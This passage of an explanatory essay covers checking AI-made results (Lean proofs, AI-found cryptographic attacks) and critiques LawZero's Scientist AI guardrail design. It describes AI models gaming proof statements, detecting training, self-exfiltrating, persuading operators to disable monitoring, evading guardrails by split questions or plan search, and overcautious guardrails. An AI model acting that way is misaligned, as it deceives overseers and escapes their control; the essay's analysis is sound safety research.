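They don't establish what the theorem means for other questions. VP ≠ VNP resembles P ≠ NP, but Fortnow stresses that it doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because programs that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, trying random inputs is an easy way to test whether such a program always gives zero, but testing whether a simple circuit of ANDs and ORs can ever output "true" is as hard as finding the 300 friends. He still called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field, at least for now.

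### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Division by zero is a simple example. Every operation in Lean has to return a value for every input, so the library sets x/0 to 0. This is convenient and usually harmless, but it makes the following proof valid:

```
example : ∃ r : ℝ, 0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ 5 ∧ 600 / r ≤ 60 :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
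```

Suppose an engineer wrote this statement to ask whether a pump that moves at most 5 liters a minute can fill a 600-liter tank within an hour. It can't, since that takes at least 10 liters a minute. But the proof uses a rate of 0, which means the pump is off. Lean evaluates 600/0 as 0, so the filling time comes out as 0 minutes, which is within the hour. Changing `0 ≤ r` to `0 < r` fixes the mistake, and the kernel then rejects every attempted proof.

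Experts have to watch for the same problem in serious work. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero, takes a few lines to state in Lean's main library. Those lines explicitly exclude the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean.

Errors in longer definitions are harder to see. If a slip in the definition of VP excluded nearly every formula, VP ≠ VNP would be easy to prove, but the proof would be worthless. One precaution is to prove familiar facts from the same definitions, such as that the determinant is in VP. The risk is greatest when an AI writes both the statement and the proof, because training a model to get proofs accepted may reward it for choosing an easier statement.

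### Proofs that nobody understands

A person can also have a checked proof of exactly the right statement without knowing why it is true. In a dialogue from November 2026, Fortnow mentions a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

OpenAI produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture says that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% can be as hard as finding the 300 friends. The proof had a Lean version, but Aaronson wrote the day after its release that apparently no human had understood it, and that the same was true of almost all the other results.

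His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because many of its citations were irrelevant. She then studied it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In less than four weeks she was giving talks that explained its main ideas.

Some researchers are content to trust the computer's check. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumes that an AI's solution to a problem he left open in 2016 is correct, partly because there is reportedly a Lean version. Fortnow says in his dialogue that people read proofs mostly to learn techniques for proving new theorems, and that a mathematician who wants a related theorem can now ask ChatGPT for it.

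Accepting a computer-checked proof without understanding it is reasonable for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. But people who don't understand a proof also depend on AI for the next proof, and they are less likely to notice when a formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. Explaining machine-written proofs is therefore useful even after Lean has verified them. When a start-up used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, four Stanford researchers wrote a detailed explanation of the proof. Another computer scientist, quoted by 72news.ru, thinks mathematicians can reuse its methods.

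### Where else checking is cheap

Few fields have a check as good as Lean's. Many have one that is cheap but incomplete, or informative but slow:

| Task | How to check the answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hospital shifts | a program looks for gaps and double bookings | a better schedule |
| Translating a program into another language | run both versions on the same inputs | inputs that nobody tried |
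| Designing a protein binder | make the protein and measure it, over days or weeks | side effects in patients |
| Forecasting an election | wait for the result | whether a 70% forecast should have been 60% |
| Diagnosing a patient | further tests, or years of follow-up | illnesses that never come to light |
| Reforming a country's banks | adopt the plan and watch | what would have happened without it |

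Checking software could become more like checking mathematics, because programmers can use proof assistants to prove that a program meets a formal specification. But they would still have to write a specification that describes what users want, which is much harder for a hospital's records system than for a function that sorts a list.

The effort needed to check a result can vary even within one field. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green compares two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026. The first was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anyone could check it by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the secret key. The second was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. An attack that is faster in theory may still take far too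 long to run, so researchers have to check the mathematics. Lean can help, but Green warns that experts often still need to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

### When a correct answer is dangerous

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that encryption relies on the unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time. If an AI found such a method, its answers would be easy to check, which would also make them easy to misuse, because a criminal could confirm that a stolen key works without understanding how the AI found it.

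The HAWK attack did no harm, because HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public in July. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

On November 30, Anthropic published four more papers, this time on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some *post-quantum* methods, which are meant to resist quantum computers. One paper contained a quantum attack that is faster than earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Similarly, a method that takes 10^40 × n steps is faster than one that takes 2^n steps only when n is above about 140. At n = 100, the first takes about 10^42 steps and the second about 10^30.

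Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that a group of more than 20 cryptographers concluded the attack fell far short of breaking current standards, although rumors had suggested something much worse. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it.

But the labs had also found weaknesses they did not publish. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods immediately. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research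 and continue it only in small teams working closely with the agency.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement that announced no pause. They wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, and planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

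The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that labs should be careful about disclosing weaknesses, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

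She is probably right that a pause wouldn't stop rivals from finding the same weaknesses. A pause might give organizations more time to replace vulnerable systems, but only if they already knew which ones to replace, and labs that stop looking for weaknesses can't warn them. Confining the work to small teams is easier to justify, since fewer people could leak or steal a method before the repairs are finished.

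Such secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the findings or the decisions based on them. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers urged labs to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put in. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so the public can't easily tell whether the agency wants a weakness kept secret until people are safe from it or for as long as the agency can use it.

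## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that a bank will fail or that a drug is safe. On such questions, people usually have to decide how far to trust the system that answers. Yoshua Bengio, who blames the recent misbehavior of AI agents on how companies train them, wants to train a system that predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome.

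Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build this system, which it calls *Scientist AI*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, according to LawZero (2026). The money will pay for more researchers, computing power in Canada and an office in Berlin (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

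People could ask Scientist AI about anything, so it would not be narrow. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the actions open to a system), and proposes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In Aguirre's terms, such a system would be strong in generality and intelligence but weak in autonomy.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that it is safe. Its core is the *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For example, given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

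### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn to continue text as people would, and people write with goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text mentioning bad behavior become more likely to behave that way.

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a step called *contextualization* would first label each record as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records what was said, the source and the date. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would enter the data as a statement that the Flat Earth Society made in 2025. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it.

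Suppose a seller advertises that a supplement prevents colds, and the Predictor starts with a 10% probability that it does. Sellers advertise useless products almost as readily as useful ones, so the ad might be 95% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false. The ad multiplies the odds by 95/90, which raises the probability to only 10.5%. The data also include a trial that found no benefit, a result that is 10% likely if the supplement works and 95% likely if it doesn't. This lowers the Predictor's probability to about 1.2%, whereas a model that had learned to imitate the seller would still recommend the supplement.

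This is *Bayesian* updating. If P₀ stands for the starting probabilities and Dₙ for a dataset of n records, the target of training is

Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ),

the probabilities that follow from the data. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor *honest* if it approximates Pₙ. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be incomplete and the exact calculation would take far too much computing power.

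For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system combines these into a probability for the answer. Users can read the statements as an explanation of the final probability.

Contextualization is the least developed part of the design. Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but provide no finished algorithm. Real records will often be hard to label. For instance, Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model were much better than those from an outside test, and each figure is both a measurement and a claim.

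The rule of treating doubtful records as claims is cautious, but it leaves few plain facts to learn from in subjects such as politics or history. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons, so the Predictor gets practice at judging facts in every subject. They expect true explanations to prevail because one fact can account for many people's claims. That is plausible for the boiling point of a chemical, which many people have measured independently, but less so for a popular myth, which people repeat because they heard it from one another.

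### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could also become accurate by changing the world to fit its predictions. LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game.

*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to prevent this. Developers finalize the data before training starts and score the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit those data. The real-world effects of its answers never influence which version they select.

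LawZero's rule also forbids some choices that seem harmless, such as using what happened after a release to choose between versions of the current Predictor. Suppose a company releases two versions of a market forecaster and keeps the one with the better record. If traders act on the forecasts, that version may have the better record because it moved the market more, so the company would have selected partly for influence when it meant to select for accuracy. Developers can still add what happened after a release to the data for a later Predictor, as ordinary records.

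The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. It learns from past events how causes lead to effects, so it can predict an outcome without having any preference about it, much as a seismologist can predict what an earthquake would do to a city.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They consider swaps of future events that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way.

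In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one random step at a time, and the Predictor's forecasts affect the odds of each step. Left and right are mirror images. If a Predictor respects this symmetry and pushes the marker right at −3, it must push it left equally hard at +3, and it can't push it either way at 0. It therefore can't steer the marker toward +5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at 0.

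It could still steer the marker toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection works only for goals that have an equally likely alternative, and Bengio and colleagues haven't analyzed how many real goals do. They also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to test whether training meets the definition.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

An unbiased answer can still be dangerous, so the Predictor would run inside a scaffold that can withhold its answers. Designers first choose a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it doesn't. It then calculates

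increase in risk = logit P(H | answer) − logit P(H | no answer),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the *log-odds*. If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. These are the results for α = 1:

| Risk of harm without the answer | Risk with the answer | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | released |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | withheld |
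| 20% | 40% | 0.98 | released |

In the second row, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to −4.6. The third row shows a weakness of the rule, which allows an answer that adds 20 percentage points of risk but blocks the second-row answer, which adds less than one point. A threshold of 1 allows any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 2.7, however high those odds already are. Designers could set a lower threshold where the risk is already high, but Bengio and colleagues leave variable thresholds to future work.

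In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

A user might split a dangerous question into parts, as a customer might order a dangerous gene in pieces. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and each of ten answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Each answer stays under a threshold of 1, but together they raise the risk to about 13%. Remembering the earlier answers doesn't solve this by itself, because the rule checks only how much each new answer adds to the risk at that point. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but they haven't worked out how.

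The rule also assumes that refusing to answer is the safe choice. That is usually true when the question is about making toxins, but not when a doctor urgently needs to know whether an antidote will work.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the Predictor understates the harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that understates harm enough to matter.

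They call a Predictor *dangerous* if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, raise the total risk of H by more than a limit A_safe:

logit Pₙ(H | guarded Predictor in use) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers at all) > A_safe.

For example, H might be the system copying itself to an outside server, or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. The definition measures risk by Pₙ, the ideal probabilities given the data, rather than by what would really happen. So a Predictor that helps people make a poisonous new chemical doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests that the chemical is poisonous.

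Bengio and colleagues first argue that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. For 100 initially healthy users to be severely harmed, the Predictor might have to rate 100 harmful replies to each user as safe, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

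The rarity of dangerous Predictors is only weak evidence that training will avoid them, since accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random ones and training still finds accurate ones. The argument also depends on training not favoring dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect training to find these only by accident, because it never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world.

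They combine the two ideas by sorting Predictors into bands with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictors' settings are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Their main theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

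If, in each band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, so the average over all bands can't exceed that limit.

The theorem is correct, but it is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and nobody has measured either. The figure of 10^−20,000 can't replace those measurements, because errors in a trained system often have a common cause. KataGo repeatedly misjudged rings without any plan to lose, apparently because its network had learned one bad shortcut. A Predictor that learned to treat every calm, polite reply as safe could make most of the 10,000 errors for that one reason.

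Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their figure only gives a sense of scale. They also note in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors have little effect on the training score. KataGo's mistakes had little effect on its training score because rings hardly ever came up in its training games. To reduce this risk, the design requires that a minimum share of training questions be about harm, but this doesn't guarantee that the right questions are included.

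### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The case for the design as a whole rests on six main assumptions:

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| The data are correctly labeled, and nobody chose them to steer the Predictor | requirements, with no finished method |
| A statement such as "X is true" means to the Predictor what it means to people | informal arguments and proposed tests |
| With enough computing, the Predictor approaches Pₙ | assumed, with no estimate of the computing needed |
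| The guardrail would be safe enough if it used Pₙ itself | has to be checked or assumed for each kind of harm |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | a geometric argument, with no measurement |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | an argument from consequence-invariant training, with no measurement |

The two assumptions about dangerous Predictors have the least support, and experiments can refute them more easily than confirm them. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would disprove the claim that they are rare, but finding none might only mean that the search missed them. Choosing settings at random almost never produces a good Predictor, so researchers can't use it to sample the bands that matter most.

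A simpler result doesn't need these two assumptions. If the Predictor gets close enough to Pₙ, and a guardrail using Pₙ would be safe, then the real system will be safe too. But this result applies only in the limit of unlimited computing, and doesn't cover a Predictor that is still approaching Pₙ.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument covers only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals or makes errors that have the same effect as hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, questions crafted to fool the system, agents that other people build on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors working together.

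These exclusions cover most of the harm in the earlier cases, including wrong diagnoses, attacks on KataGo and the misuse of protein design tools. Some features of the design might still help. For example, the system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote them, so they should affect it less than they would affect a chatbot that follows instructions. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in practice.

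The Predictor might also contain information that it can't express in words. Getting a model to report everything it has learned is known as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer's statements have to improve the predictions, so they are harder to fake than an explanation that a chatbot adds after its answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio argues that such a system might fail to report some of what it has learned, but that people could trust its confident answers.

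LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, but also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of training the Predictor, but users will still lose some accurate and useful answers whenever the guardrail is too cautious.

LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In one, researchers would rephrase or translate a statement and check whether its estimated probability stays the same. In another, they would retrain an existing language model with LawZero's method and compare it with the original. They would have to train the Predictor itself from scratch, since a language model has already learned to imitate people.

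In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed only one experiment, which used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters rather than the Predictor. Researchers disturbed each model's internal signals while it processed one sentence in a text, and the models could easily identify the sentence. Developers sometimes use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. This result is a reason to be careful with tests of current models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

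### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor without goals can affect the world when people read its answers. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it gives a probability of 20% or less, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing. If it gives a higher number, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90%. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be accurate.

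Bengio and colleagues ask for a forecast q that remains correct after its release:

q = P(the bank fails | the system releases q).

Both 5% and 90% satisfy this equation, so the scaffold can't choose between them on accuracy. It has to use a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, which here would be 5%. This is a sensible solution, but whoever writes the rule is deciding what happens to the bank. The choice would be far more controversial for a forecast that could swing an election.

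Sometimes no forecast is correct. If drivers avoid a road whenever the predicted chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 80% otherwise. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, 50%, which is still off by 30 percentage points.

Stuart Armstrong, who doubted in 2012 that tools would be much safer than agents, later proposed another solution, the *counterfactual oracle*. A random device hides a small share of the oracle's answers, perhaps one in 100, before anyone can read them. The oracle earns reward only for these hidden answers, based on how well they match what then happens. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the bank example, its forecast would be 5%, because a hidden forecast can't start a run.

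The drawback is that such an answer may stop being true once people read it. This is fine for a warning, because a city that asks how many people will catch the flu wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so that it can plan a response. The forecast is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after it is public.

Scientist AI is supposed to answer both kinds of question, and its guardrail depends on comparing them. Its protection also differs from Armstrong's arrangement, which removes the incentive to manipulate people from a system that may be trying to earn reward. LawZero wants to train a system that isn't trying to earn anything. If that training failed and the Predictor developed a goal, the equation for q would offer little protection, because the Predictor would supply the probabilities in it.

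### Whether a system without goals can compete

Customers want agents that do the work for them, so a system that only gives probabilities may struggle to find users. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can take actions, such as searching the web, querying databases or running simulations, and pass the results to the Predictor. They also argue that the Predictor should be able to match a language model's ability because their data contain everything a language model learns from, though they haven't tested this.

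They do rule out letting the Predictor learn by trial and error in the world, which Gwern considered a major advantage of agents. LawZero could probably still use proof checking and code execution in training, since neither affects the outside world. Skills that people learn only by dealing with others, such as negotiation, would be harder to learn from a fixed set of records.

But Scientist AI can be useful without replacing agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. The Predictor would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high.

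This is a more realistic goal, but it has the same problem as the sepsis alarm. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 101, only one of them harmful. Users might turn off a guardrail that raised 100 false alarms for every real one.

The guardrail also works only if the Predictor can understand the agent's actions. If the agent is much more capable than the Predictor, the Predictor may not recognize that a few lines of ordinary-looking code are part of an attack. An honest Predictor should then be uncertain, and a cautious guardrail would block such code even when it is harmless, which adds to the false alarms. Making the guardrail less strict would let more attacks through, but companies in a competitive market may soon abandon one that blocks too much.

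### How a scaffold can turn the Predictor into an agent

Scientist AI could serve as the `predict` function in Karnofsky's short 2012 program. If a scaffold then carried out the best action, the whole system would be an agent, even though the Predictor hadn't changed.

Bengio and colleagues accept this, and LawZero is already working on agents of this kind. They argue that the goal would at least be in ordinary code that people can read, rather than hidden among the numbers of a trained network. That would be an advantage, since investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to reconstruct the agents' reasons from transcripts. But a readable goal can still be a bad one, as George Dantzig found with his vinegar diet.

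*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, objects that even a question such as "How can cancer be cured?" could lead to an agent, because the answer might include building one. The Predictor alone wouldn't produce such a plan, since it only returns probabilities for statements it is given. Another part of the system would have to propose the plan, and the guardrail could then estimate its risks. The objection therefore applies mainly to the part that proposes plans and to how well the guardrail estimates their risks.

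That judgment becomes harder when an agent searches for plans that will pass. Suppose a guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. It protects well against a system that proposes ten harmful plans, but one that proposes 100,000 will get about ten through. Researchers used the same kind of search to beat KataGo.

The definition of harm would come under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues say that H doesn't have to be perfect for their argument, and that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve AI alignment by itself. Their argument doesn't need such a definition because it considers only a Predictor with no goals, which has no reason to look for loopholes. An agent built around the Predictor may have a reason, so it would need its own safety case. The guardrail is also part of the scaffold, so anyone with a full copy of the Predictor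 could run it without the guardrail.
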